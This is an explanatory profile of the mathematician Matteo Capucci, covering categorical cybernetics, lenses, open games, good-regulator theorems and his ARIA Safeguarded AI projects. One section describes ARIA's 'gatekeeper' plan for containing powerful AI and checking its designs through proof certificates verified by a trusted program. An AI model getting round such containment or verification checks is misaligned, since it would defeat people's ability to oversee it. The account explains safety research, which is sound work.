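# Matteo Capucci: from categorical cybernetics at Strathclyde to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

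## Who is Matteo Capucci, and how did he come to study agents with category theory?

Matteo Capucci is an Italian mathematician who works in applied category theory, which applies a very abstract part of mathematics to problems in other fields. He studies systems that act on their surroundings and adjust to the results, such as players in a game, programs that learn from data, or the controller of a machine. He began doctoral research at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow in 2020. A year later he and three others co-wrote a founding paper of categorical cybernetics, which uses category theory to describe control, learning and strategic choice in one framework. He also works as an independent researcher on Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

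Capucci describes his aim on his homepage as "a principled mathematical description of open complex systems", especially those that show agency. An open system has connections to the outside, so something else can plug into it.

### Maps, parts and feedback

Category theory is the mathematics of things and the maps between them. A map can be almost anything that leads from one thing to another, such as a calculation, a physical process, or a translation between two descriptions. Category theorists study how maps compose, meaning what you get when one map starts where another ends. They pay little attention to what the things are made of.

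When a person steers a sailing boat, the compass turns the boat's heading into a reading, the person turns the reading into a rudder angle, and the rudder and the water turn that angle into a new heading. Each step is a map, and the steps fit together because each takes the previous one's output as its input. If an autopilot replaces the person, the compass and the hull need no new description, since the autopilot also turns a reading into an angle. This property is called compositionality, which means that the whole can be described from its parts and the way they join.

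The boat is also the oldest example in cybernetics, whose name comes from the Greek for steering. In *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations*, Pangaro (2020) describes a sailor who sets a course, drifts off it because of wind or tide, and corrects the error. The sailor then checks the new heading against the compass and repeats the process. This loop is called feedback, and cybernetics studies systems that use it to steer themselves or that something else steers with it. In his slides *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2022) defines cybernetic systems as "systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback", and says they can be found in control theory, game theory and learning theory.

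Feedback makes compositionality harder to achieve. Someone who corrects too strongly while steering a boat that responds slowly to the rudder will zigzag, even if the compass, the rudder and the person's eyesight are all fine, because the zigzag comes from how the parts are connected. Capucci's homepage lists this as a research topic called emergence, where working out how the whole behaves requires the pattern of connections as well as the behaviour of the parts.

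Games are an extreme case. Part of the outcome depends on what others do, so players often cannot see what their choices will lead to. Capucci writes that the more players there are, the harder it gets for them to reach a state that benefits them all. A compositional theory of agents therefore has to track both what each agent does and what it can learn about the results of its actions.

In August 2023, Capucci copied onto his blog a passage that he counted among the best he had read on the purpose of category theory (Capucci 2023, *A complexity-taming thing*). A reader's comment credits it to Owen Lynch, a fellow category theorist. According to the passage, looking at an area of science or engineering through category theory will nearly always reveal a simplicity that nobody has yet exploited. This rule of thumb is hard to test, but it explains why Capucci has used the same set of tools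 to work on probability, games, physics and machine learning.

### Padua: a logic for chance

Capucci's career started with a University of Padua thesis, dated 17 July 2020, on stochastic calculus, the branch of probability that studies quantities that move at random over time, such as a share price. In *Internal mathematics for stochastic calculus*, Capucci (2020) asked what kind of logic suits such quantities.

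In ordinary logic, every statement is either true or false, but "The price will pass 100 by Friday" is true in some possible outcomes and false in others. So Capucci built a logic tailored to a given probability space, which is a collection of possible outcomes and their chances. He used topos theory, a part of category theory for constructing alternative universes of mathematics, each with its own internal logic. He called the central construction the Scott tripos.

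He then turned to how an observer of a random process gains information over time, which probabilists describe with an object called a filtration. Capucci derived a family of logical operators from a filtration. Roughly, such operators separate what the information at a given moment settles from what it leaves open. They resemble the operators that computer scientists use to reason about what a running program must do and what it may do. A real connection might have let methods for checking programs carry over to random processes. Capucci looked for one in two standard logics of programs, CTL* and PDL, but found that their operators are not related to the ones that come from a filtration.

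He kept the interest in logics for systems that change over time, and it came back years later in his project for ARIA.

### Glasgow, 2020

The University of Strathclyde records a research studentship for Capucci from 1 October 2020 to 1 October 2024, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public body. He joined the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group, which applies category theory and logic to computing.

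Accounts of who supervised him differ. A 2021 podcast listed Neil Ghani and Scott Cunningham as his supervisors, while nLab, a wiki by and for category theorists, lists Ghani. The university's grant record lists Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg as principal investigator and Robert Atkey as co-investigator, and mentions neither Ghani nor Cunningham. These accounts may be consistent, because the investigators on a grant are responsible for the grant but don't necessarily supervise the student. Ghani seems the most likely main supervisor, since he is the only person named in two of the accounts. Capucci worked with several of these people. In June 2021 he shared an award for a distinguished presentation with Ghani, Nordvall Forsberg and J. Ledent, and Atkey later became his co-author.

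The timing of Capucci's move to Glasgow mattered because, within about a year, the group he joined had gained researchers working on both games and machine learning. He describes this briefly in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, 2023). Jules Hedges had spent several years on compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small ones, and in 2019 he coined the term "categorical cybernetics". Hedges moved to Glasgow the following year, just as Capucci, who had a background in logic and probability, arrived to start his PhD. Bruno Gavranović had already been at the MSP group for a year, applying category theory to machine learning.

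In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, Hedges defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. He reports that the mathematics of control, when written in category theory, overlaps heavily with that of learning and of strategic analysis. The overlap lies in processes where some information seems to flow backwards. The best-known example is backpropagation, which trains a neural network by sending a correction back from its output to its input after it computes an answer. Hedges saw the same structure in several other processes, including Bayesian inference (updating beliefs on evidence) and the machinery inside compositional game theory. The tool for describing this structure is the optic, a two-way process that sends information forward and then passes a response back.

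Machine learning researchers already build systems out of parts but describe this informally, and he also expected category theory to give them a precise way to describe it. He thought its models would be easier to implement, too, because they look much like programs.

The word "cybernetics" was a risky choice. In popular use it had drifted towards biotechnology, and it had a bad reputation among academics. Hedges attributes that reputation to a cycle of hype in the 1960s and 1970s, when people claimed too much for the field and it collapsed. He wanted to revive the word because he thought its subject matter was more important than ever and, he admits, because it was too cool to leave unused.

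In May 2021, less than eight months into Capucci's studentship, Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel (2021) set out the new group's common framework in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*. In July 2022 Strathclyde hosted the field's main international meeting. Master and Lewis (2023), in *Fifth International Conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT 2022)*, count 59 contributed talks, and the proceedings include a paper Capucci wrote alone on how to represent feedback in games.

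### What became of the group

Hedges stayed at Strathclyde. The Foresight Institute's *Jules Hedges* describes him as a lecturer in computer science whose main interests are microeconomics and machine learning, and as a co-founder of the CyberCat Institute and the company 20squares.

Gavranović earned his doctorate at Strathclyde with *Fundamental components of deep learning* (2024), a thesis in which he looks for a single mathematical foundation for the many designs of neural network. He also led a position paper arguing that category theory can provide a general theory of such designs, and he joined Symbolica, a start-up George Morgan founded after leaving Tesla. According to Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), the investor Vinod Khosla liked the paper's direction and invested another $30 million, and Morgan hired more category theorists, including Ghani.

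When Gavranović (2024) announced the news on a discussion server for category theorists, one of them worried that technology hype would leave the whole subject stranded. Gavranović called the concern justified and said it was easy to overpromise. In February 2025, Baez, a mathematician who has followed the field for decades, reported that Morgan and the category theorists had fallen out over the company's direction. He said that Morgan had dismissed some of them and another had resigned, but he did not name them.

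Ghani works on the mathematics of programming and co-wrote the original work on compositional game theory. According to Baez, by early 2025 he and Hedges were both at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit company that uses category theory to check AI systems. ARIA also supports that lab, so several members of the Glasgow circle joined the same programme as Capucci by separate routes.

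The CyberCat Institute, which grew out of the same ideas, dates its beginnings to 2022, as a network of researchers who wanted to develop categorical cybernetics and show that it had commercial value. Its first commercial product was the Open Game Engine, software for modelling games. In 2023 this became 20squares, a company that designs and models economic incentives, mostly for blockchain projects. The institute describes 20squares as profitable, and 20squares provided the seed money when the network incorporated a non-profit in 2024.

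Two more technologies, a dynamic pricing engine and a new approach to quantum cryptography, moved towards becoming companies that year. The pricing engine's first major client was an international airline, and the cryptography work attracted venture capital. The institute hoped to spin off one or two companies a year from then on. These details all come from the institute itself. They are decent evidence that customers and investors have paid for the work, but they don't show how much of the value came from the category theory and how much from good economists and programmers.

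More recently, the CyberCat Institute adopted the motto "Governance and control for the age of AI". Capucci has no documented role in the institute. He does not appear in its published history, and his homepage does not mention it, but he works in the same field as the people behind it and shares several co-authors with them.

Much of the field's daily discussion takes place on the server where Gavranović made his announcement, which runs on Zulip, a chat program that sorts conversations by topic. Capucci is the contact for invitations to the server and for its public archive, which holds years of technical discussion. In his own thread there, *Matteo Capucci*, Capucci (2022) announced a reading list on double categories, structures with two kinds of map that later became central to his research. He has also contributed to 159 pages of the nLab.

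### The doctorate

No public record shows that Strathclyde has awarded Capucci his PhD. His studentship ended in October 2024. At the end of December 2025, his homepage stated that he was "in the process of submitting" the thesis, and in March 2026 nLab still listed him as completing it. As of May 2026, his university profile listed no thesis.

His affiliations do not show whether he has completed his degree. Capucci (2025) listed Strathclyde and ARIA in *A Taste of Quantitative Logic*, for a seminar in November 2025. The title page of *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) has "University of Strathclyde and Independent Researcher", with an address in Modena, Italy. A person can have a university affiliation before finishing a degree, after it or without one, so the safest statement is that he was close to submitting at the end of 2025 and that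 the outcome is not public.

His interests had shifted by then. His homepage lists categorical game theory as "dormant research", along with emergence and the more technical work on optics. His active topics include a general theory of how systems fit together and a logic in which truth comes in degrees. ARIA funds his work on both.

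## How does categorical cybernetics describe an agent?

In categorical cybernetics, an agent is whatever sets the adjustable part of a process and then gets a response that depends on the result. Capucci and colleagues built this description in 2021 from simpler pieces, starting with the lens.

### Lenses and optics

A lens is a pair of maps. The forward map takes an input and computes an output. The backward map takes the original input and a response to the output, and computes a response to the input.

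*Open games* (Hedges, 2020) introduces lenses alongside the chain rule of calculus. For example, suppose one lens multiplies by 3 and the next one squares. An input of 2 goes forward to 6 and then to 36. On the way back, each lens receives the rate at which the final result changes with its output, and computes the rate for its input. The squaring lens receives a rate of 1 and multiplies it by twice its input of 6, which gives 12. The tripling lens multiplies that by 3, which gives 36. This is the derivative of (3x)² at x = 2, so a tiny increase in the input raises the final result by about 36 times as much.

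The squaring lens needed the number 6, which the forward pass had to compute first. A backward map therefore takes the original input as well as the response. If two lenses have forward maps v₁ and v₂ and backward maps u₁ and u₂, the backward map of their composite is u(x, z) = u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), z)).

Lenses come from database theory, where a lens's forward map extracts part of a database and its backward map writes edits to that part back into the whole. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) describes the players in a game as lenses, with preferences about the feedback they receive.

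An optic is more general than a lens. Its forward half produces an output and a memory, and its backward half combines the memory with the response. The memory can be anything, whereas a lens always keeps a copy of its input. Two optics count as the same if they differ only in whether some processing of the memory happens before storage or after retrieval, because that difference can't be observed from outside. The extra generality helps when copying needs care, as it does with random processes, where copying the result of one die roll is different from rolling two dice.

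### Adding a controller

The Para construction gives a process an extra input, called a parameter. A parametrised map from X to Y consists of a parameter set P and a map that takes an element of P and an element of X to an element of Y. If two such processes run one after the other, the combined process has both parameters, just as a two-layer neural network has two sets of weights. Reparametrisation attaches a further map to the parameter. On a boat, for example, a linkage converts the position of the wheel into a rudder angle, so the person steering controls the angle only through the wheel.

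Capucci and colleagues apply Para to optics. A parametrised optic takes a parameter from a controller and an input from its surroundings, and sends out an output. When a response to that output arrives, the optic sends one response back to the source of the input and another to the controller. In the slides for their 2021 talk, Capucci and colleagues' central claim is that parametrised optics are the right setting for cybernetic processes. They draw the same diagram for four fields and change only the labels.

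| Field | What the controller sets | What comes back to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Parameters, such as a network's weights | Gradient on the parameters |
| Game theory | Strategies | Individual payoffs |
| Variational inference (approximate Bayesian updating) | Parameters | Errors |
| Reinforcement learning | Policies | Value of the policy |

A footnote in the paper adds that whether a system has agency depends on how someone chooses to model it. A process with a parameter is an ordinary process with one of its inputs drawn differently, so someone could draw the wind as the boat's controller without contradicting the equations.

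### A learner with one weight

Take a learner that multiplies its input x by a weight p. Suppose p = 3, x = 2 and the correct answer is 10.

1. The forward pass computes 3 × 2 = 6 and stores the 3 and the 2.
2. The loss is half the squared error, ½(6 − 10)² = 8. Its slope with respect to the output is 6 − 10 = −4, and this slope is the response that comes back.
3. The backward pass uses the stored numbers to compute two responses. The response for the input is −4 × 3 = −12, which an earlier layer would use if there were one. The response for the weight is −4 × 2 = −8.
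4. Gradient descent, which is itself a lens, sits on the parameter. Its forward map passes p along unchanged. Its backward map subtracts a fraction of the gradient, here 0.1, so the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8.

With p = 3.8 the learner outputs 7.6, and the loss falls from 8 to 2.88. More steps bring p closer to 5, the correct value. In this description the agent is gradient descent, and it steers the network.

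Changing the sign of the step gives an agent that increases the loss. Capucci and colleagues use this to describe generative adversarial networks, where one network makes fake samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Both networks get the same training signal, but one decreases the loss and the other increases it. The network that judges samples appears twice in their diagram, once for fake samples and once for real ones. A map copies one set of weights to both places, so the two copies act as a single player.

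### Two players in a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory traditionally assumes that players choose perfectly and consider what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise. A small step in a good direction is not enough to describe such players, so Capucci and colleagues use selection functions, which take the payoff of each option and return the options the agent would accept. The most common one, argmax, returns the options with the highest payoff.

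In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An operation called the Nash product combines the two selection functions. It selects a pair of moves only if each player accepts their own move while the other's stays fixed. If both cooperate, either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so the product excludes that pair. If only one cooperates, that player could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so the product excludes those pairs too. If both defect, a player who switched would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only pair selected and the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their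 move alone.

Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. But reaching it from mutual defection requires both players to change their moves at once, and the Nash product only tests changes by one player at a time.

The paper then gives both decisions to one player who maximises the sum of the payoffs. The moves and payoffs stay the same, and only the part of the diagram that describes the players changes. The possible sums are 6, 5, 5 and 2, so this player picks mutual cooperation. If defecting against a cooperator had a payoff of 7, the player would have one side defect instead. Earlier versions of open games, the building blocks of compositional game theory, treated a player and a decision as the same thing, which caused problems when one player made several decisions.

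### The missing feedback mechanism

Capucci and colleagues write that their general structure lacks "a feedback mechanism, central in cybernetics". The structure carries responses backwards to the agent, but does not specify how the agent uses them to make its next choice. For learners, Capucci and colleagues fill this gap with gradient descent. In games, the selection functions evaluate finished choices from outside the system.

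In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) described what he called a serious conceptual flaw in the open games he and his colleagues had built. By the 2021 definition, an agent is a system plugged into the process it controls, but the players' preferences in these games were just labels on the parameters. He concluded that their "open games with agency" had no agents. Capucci wanted the players' reasoning to take place inside the game, so he borrowed the term "diegetic" from film and fiction, where it describes whatever exists inside the world of the story, such as dialogue but not a voice-over.

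His main change was to send back the whole payoff function instead of a single payoff. A player who learns only that they got 1 can't tell whether another move would have given a higher payoff. Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each learns that, with the other's move held fixed, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5, so the best reply is to defect. If both defect, each learns that cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so each keeps defecting. Capucci proves that, in a standard game with any finite number of players, a choice of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is among the best replies the game returns for that choice.

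This resembles what happens in the learner, which used the slope of −4, not the loss of 8, to calculate its new weight. The slope shows how the loss would change if the output changed a little. A payoff function gives a player the same kind of information about every alternative, however different. The two kinds of feedback also travel backwards in much the same way, so Capucci treats feedback in games as a form of backpropagation.

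Capucci also found that splitting a payoff function between two players loses information, whereas splitting a learner's gradient between two weights does not. At mutual defection, neither player's message contains the payoff of 3 that each would get if both cooperated. He calls the splitting step the Nashator and traces much of the complexity of non-cooperative games to it. The Nashator is a standard way to break up a coalition, but there is no standard way to form one, because the members first have to agree on how to share the payoffs.

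The theorem is close to the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so its main use is to confirm that the translation works. It does not show whether or how players would reach an equilibrium. The framework already built up a system's design from its parts, but Capucci and Myers, in *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes* (August 2023), were still looking for tools to do the same for its behaviour. They proposed to describe a behaviour as a map from a very simple system into the one under study. A map from a system that never changes picks out a Nash equilibrium, and a map from a clock picks out one possible course of a controlled machine over time.

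### Does a good controller contain a model of its world?

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Control theorists developed a related idea, the internal model principle. It holds that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can cancel out disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. Many cognitive scientists also think that brains use internal models, often as part of Bayesian reasoning. Capucci and his co-authors asked whether these are the same kind of model in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025).

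Suppose the wind around a boat repeats a fixed cycle: from the left and cold, from the right and cold, from the left and warm, from the right and warm. An autopilot that holds the course alternates between leaning left and leaning right. Once it is synchronised with the wind, it no longer needs compass readings. It then models the wind in the control theorist's sense, because its two states are a simplified version of the wind's four and occur in the matching order.

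The same match, read backwards, assigns a set of possible winds to each state of the autopilot. An observer can treat that set as a belief. When the autopilot is in its "left" state, it "believes" that the wind is from the left and either cold or warm. For this interpretation to be consistent, the beliefs must change as a correct reasoner's would. Someone who knew only that the wind was from the left should next expect it from the right, either cold or warm, and the autopilot's next state represents that belief.

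Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of this kind yields a consistent Bayesian interpretation. They believe this is the first formal link between the two notions of model. The beliefs in these interpretations are very simple, though. They specify which situations are possible but not how probable each one is, and they never overlap. They also take no account of observations, which makes them a poor example of Bayesian reasoning.

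The internal model principle also needs strong assumptions. Once the system is on target, the controller must run without input from it, which rules out a controller that keeps correcting for random noise. To get a model of the environment alone, control theorists also assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find that assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they still get a model, but of the whole system, including the controller.

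Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's original paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), the same four researchers as before, explain that the original theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. They proved a new version that drops the assumptions of the internal model principle.

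They start with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of situations that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the situation stays in the good set for ever. Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 24 °C. If the room starts between 20 °C and 23 °C with the heating on, or between 21 °C and 24 °C with it off, one of these two conditions will hold at every later step, so the room will stay within the required range.

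The observer can interpret those ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, so "on" means "the room is between 20 °C and 23 °C". When the sensor detects 24 °C, the heating goes off and the belief becomes "between 21 °C and 24 °C". Unlike the autopilot's beliefs, these overlap and respond to what the sensor detects. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and guarantee success. A perfect reasoner would know that the room was exactly 24 °C when the heating went off, but the theorem allows an agent to forget things as long as its belief still includes the truth.

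However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, yet the theorem covers it too. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They use such trivial models to account for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators must always begin by building a model. They also stress that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, which fits the 2021 footnote about agency.

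Virgo and colleagues think their work could lay the groundwork for extracting world models from trained AI agents. The doorstop example shows that a system can succeed at a task without containing an informative model to extract.

These questions also interest people in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. On 5 March 2026, Jonty Male linked to the internal model paper in a reply to Moby-Dick (2026) in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a thread on the category theorists' chat server. Male said the paper was one of those being discussed at "the current conference". Male didn't name the conference, but it was probably Agent Foundations 2026, which Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* scheduled for 2–6 March at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 attendees.

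### New results or a new language?

So far, categorical cybernetics has mostly put known methods into one language, part of which predates the 2021 paper. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras noticed in *Backprop as Functor* (2017) that learners, lenses and open games share a structure. Hedges then proved in *From open learners to open games* (2019) that any basic supervised neural network can be seen as an open game.

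The 2021 work improved the language by linking selection functions to optics, a connection described there as previously unknown, and by separating players from decisions. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) showed that the improved open games cover the standard tree-shaped description of games, even when players can't see everything that has happened. That is a good test of the language, but it reveals nothing new about the games themselves, and the prisoner's dilemma, for example, has the same outcome as in a textbook.

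The diegetic paper explains more, because it traces the difference between games and learners to a single step. Capucci connects this to a training method that Florian Schaefer and Anima Anandkumar published in 2019, in which learners behave as if they were competing. The method suits adversarial networks better than ordinary training does, and its feedback combines in a way that resembles feedback in games. But the method predates the categorical account. A training method discovered through the framework would be much stronger evidence for it, and neither the 2021 paper nor the diegetic one contains such a method.

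The good regulator theorem is the best candidate for a new result about agents in general. Its short proof needs only sets and functions, not optics or the Para construction. But category theory helped inspire the theorem, since the idea of interpreting states as beliefs grew partly out of categorical work on Bayesian statistics. The theorem covers only systems without randomness, and its authors say that extending it to random systems is not obvious.

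A shared language can also be useful without new theorems, if it makes models easier to build and change. The CyberCat Institute has used its game-modelling software to analyse a simplified version of the protocol by which people stake money to help run the Ethereum blockchain. Modelling the same protocol with ordinary tools would show how much work the categorical approach saves.

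## How did he come to work on AI safety, and what does he say about it?

Capucci came to AI safety through his work on how systems fit together. In March 2024, a group from the Topos Institute, a category theory research centre in Berkeley, California, visited computer scientists in Oxford to discuss systems modelling. The meeting notes, LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024), name Capucci and David Jaz Myers as the developers of "double-operadic systems theory", a general account of how to join models together and compare them. The Safeguarded AI programme, which began a few months later, needed such an account. ARIA funded Myers's team and gave Capucci his own project, which was on ARIA's public list by February 2025.

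### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted numerical safety guarantees, like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, had in mind AI systems that are too powerful to release on the internet but not too clever to contain. Such a system would stay contained and work on well-specified engineering problems.

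For an electricity grid, the plan would go roughly like this:

1. People write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the grid and its surroundings. AI may help them.
2. They write a specification, which states what the grid must do or avoid. For example, it might set an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. The contained AI designs a controller for the grid. It also produces a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification when it runs in the world model.
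4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the controller goes into use only if it passes.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people can trust the result without trusting the AI that found it. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way that power lines fail, the proof doesn't cover that failure.

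The programme brought in category theorists because of the first two steps. Engineers already have many modelling languages, and a real grid mixes switches, continuous currents, random weather and perhaps a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that choosing one language would limit what the tools could be used for. The programme instead bets on a common foundation for expressing and combining all these languages. Most of them are diagrams of some kind, and category theory is good at describing how diagrams compose. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

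### Capucci's two projects

ARIA funded 22 theory projects. Capucci is principal investigator of "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A Theory of Specification Languages", which he says is worth more than £120,000. He also collaborates on "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", which he says is worth more than £500,000. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead that project, which builds on his work with them on quantitative linear logic.

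ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists both projects as active and Capucci as an independent researcher. It gives no funding amounts, start dates or end dates for either project. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In a talk in March 2025, Capucci called himself an "ARIA Creator", the agency's term for people it funds.

### A thermostat and a room

Capucci's own project builds on a theory now called the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). Its main paper is *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025). People in different fields mean different things by "system". DOTS leaves the definition open and lists what any theory of systems has to specify, including what an interface is, how systems join, and what counts as a map from one system to another.

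Suppose a thermostat controls the air vent in a room. Every minute, the room's temperature moves one degree towards the temperature of the air from the vent, until they match. The thermostat reads the room's temperature every minute. If the reading is 20 °C or less, it sets the vent to 24 °C for the next minute, and if the reading is 21 °C or more, it sets the vent to 18 °C.

A system's interface is the part that its surroundings can affect or observe. The room takes in vent air and shows a temperature, while the thermostat takes in a temperature and sets the vent air. Each is a Moore machine, which has a set S of states and two maps that together form a lens. The map v: S → O gives the output, and the map u: S × A → S takes a state and an input to the next state.

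To join the two systems, connect the room's output to the thermostat's input and the thermostat's output to the room's input. In DOTS, this wiring is an object in its own right, separate from the things it connects. For Moore machines the wiring is also a lens, so joining systems just means composing lenses. The same wiring would work for any other thermostat with the same interface. If the room starts at 20 °C with the vent at 24 °C, the joined system does this:

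| Minute | Room | Vent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 °C | 24 °C |
| 1 | 21 °C | 24 °C |
| 2 | 22 °C | 18 °C |
| 3 | 21 °C | 18 °C |
| 4 | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| 5 | 19 °C | 24 °C |
| 6 | 20 °C | 24 °C |

At minute 6 it is back where it started, and the cycle repeats.

DOTS also compares systems, using maps from one to another. Suppose a more detailed model of the room tracks humidity as well as temperature. Dropping the humidity gives a map to the simple model, provided that running the detailed model for a minute and then dropping the humidity gives the same temperature as dropping it first and then running the simple model. This fails if damp air warms more slowly, because the temperature then depends on humidity, which the simple model leaves out.

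A behaviour is again a map into the system from a very simple system. Here, a clock with six positions maps onto the cycle in the table, one position per minute. There is no map from a system that never changes, because it would have to land on a resting state, and the room and thermostat have none.

"Double" refers to these two directions, joining and comparing. Libkind and Myers explain that earlier theories handled one of them well but restricted the other. Some allowed comparisons only between systems with identical interfaces, and others required every interface to split neatly into inputs and outputs. DOTS also requires the two directions to be compatible. If the detailed room maps to the simple one, the detailed room with its thermostat maps to the simple room with its thermostat, so an engineer can simplify one part without comparing the whole system again.

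The theory is still changing. According to a March 2026 thread on the Category Theory Zulip, in which Capucci took part, the version in the 2025 paper works well when all the parts share one clock. A different version works better when each part keeps its own time, as computers on a network do.

### When the whole does something new

Suppose an engineer tests each part separately by holding its input constant until it settles. The room settles at the temperature of the vent, either 18 °C or 24 °C. The thermostat settles on a vent setting of 18 °C when the room is at 24 °C, and 24 °C when the room is at 18 °C. No room result is consistent with a thermostat result, so the tests show no joint behaviour, even though the connected system has the six-minute cycle.

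Capucci calls this emergence and defines it exactly, using a map that sends each combination of the parts' behaviours that fits the wiring to the behaviour of the whole that it produces. If this map is invertible, the parts and the wiring fully determine how the whole behaves. His slides, *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Capucci, 2025), separate two ways in which the map can fail to be invertible. The whole may have behaviours, such as the cycle, that no combination produces, or several combinations may produce the same behaviour of the whole.

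By this definition, emergence depends on what one counts as a behaviour of the parts. If the engineer had recorded how the room responds to every sequence of vent settings, and how the thermostat responds to every sequence of readings, they could have found the cycle by matching the two records. But complete records are enormous for anything larger than a toy example, so in practice one has to work out how much can be left out while still learning what one needs to know about the whole.

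### Proving that the parts are safe

A safety engineer may not need to know the exact cycle, only to prove that the room never gets too hot or too cold. Such a proof requires a logic, a precise language for stating and proving what a system must do. There are many logics, some for statements about time, such as "always" and "eventually", and others for probabilities. Capucci's ARIA project aims to classify them and make them work together, using DOTS to track how a statement about a system's parts relates to one about the whole.

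The clearest result so far is by Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Assume-guarantee reasoning is an established way to check a large system one part at a time. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For a Moore machine with a set of safe states, there are two things to prove:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
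- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

Suppose the room must stay between 18 °C and 24 °C. It will if both its starting temperature and the vent air are always in that range. The thermostat can guarantee vent air of 18 °C or 24 °C as long as its sensor works, say for any reading between 0 °C and 40 °C. Each one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. Each part relies on the other in the current minute only to stay safe in the next, so the argument is not circular. It shows that the joined system is safe for as long as it runs, without anyone having to work out the cycle.

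In the cycle, however, the room stays between 19 °C and 22 °C, a narrower range than the proof guarantees. These two certificates can't prove the narrower range because it depends on how the room and thermostat take turns. Checking parts separately saves work but can miss a good property of the whole.

Capucci and Myers noticed that the two conditions have almost the same form as the maps u and v. A certified machine is a Moore machine in which every set has a marked safe part, so the existing rules for joining machines also join their certificates. A second rule uses comparisons. If the simple room is safe and the detailed room maps to it, then the detailed room is safe in the same sense.

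They also cover systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that falls as the system returns to rest, like the height of a marble settling in a bowl. Engineers can check that the number falls without solving the equations of motion. In a system with inputs, a disturbance can push the number up, so the certificate gives a limit on how far it can rise. Joining systems adds a correction to the certificate, and stability follows only if the total correction is small enough.

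Capucci and Myers build on existing ideas to give a single set of rules for certificates across several kinds of machine. Control theorists already knew, for example, that feeding one stable system of this kind into another gives a stable system. Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work, along with specifications about whole histories, such as "the room always warms up again eventually".

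### The plan changes

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the mathematical toolkit. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon arrive anyway. Paying a dedicated team to develop them seemed much less valuable than before, and he thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

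The theory work became narrower at the same time. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that Dalrymple had cut all but a few theory teams off from the main project, leaving the others free to do what they liked. Three parts remained: software for programming with category theory, DOTS, and some example applications. By September 2026, Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on how it all worked. Baez wasn't part of the programme and apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA still lists 15 of the 22 theory projects as active, so most teams seem to have kept their grants. The seven closed projects include the one at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification.

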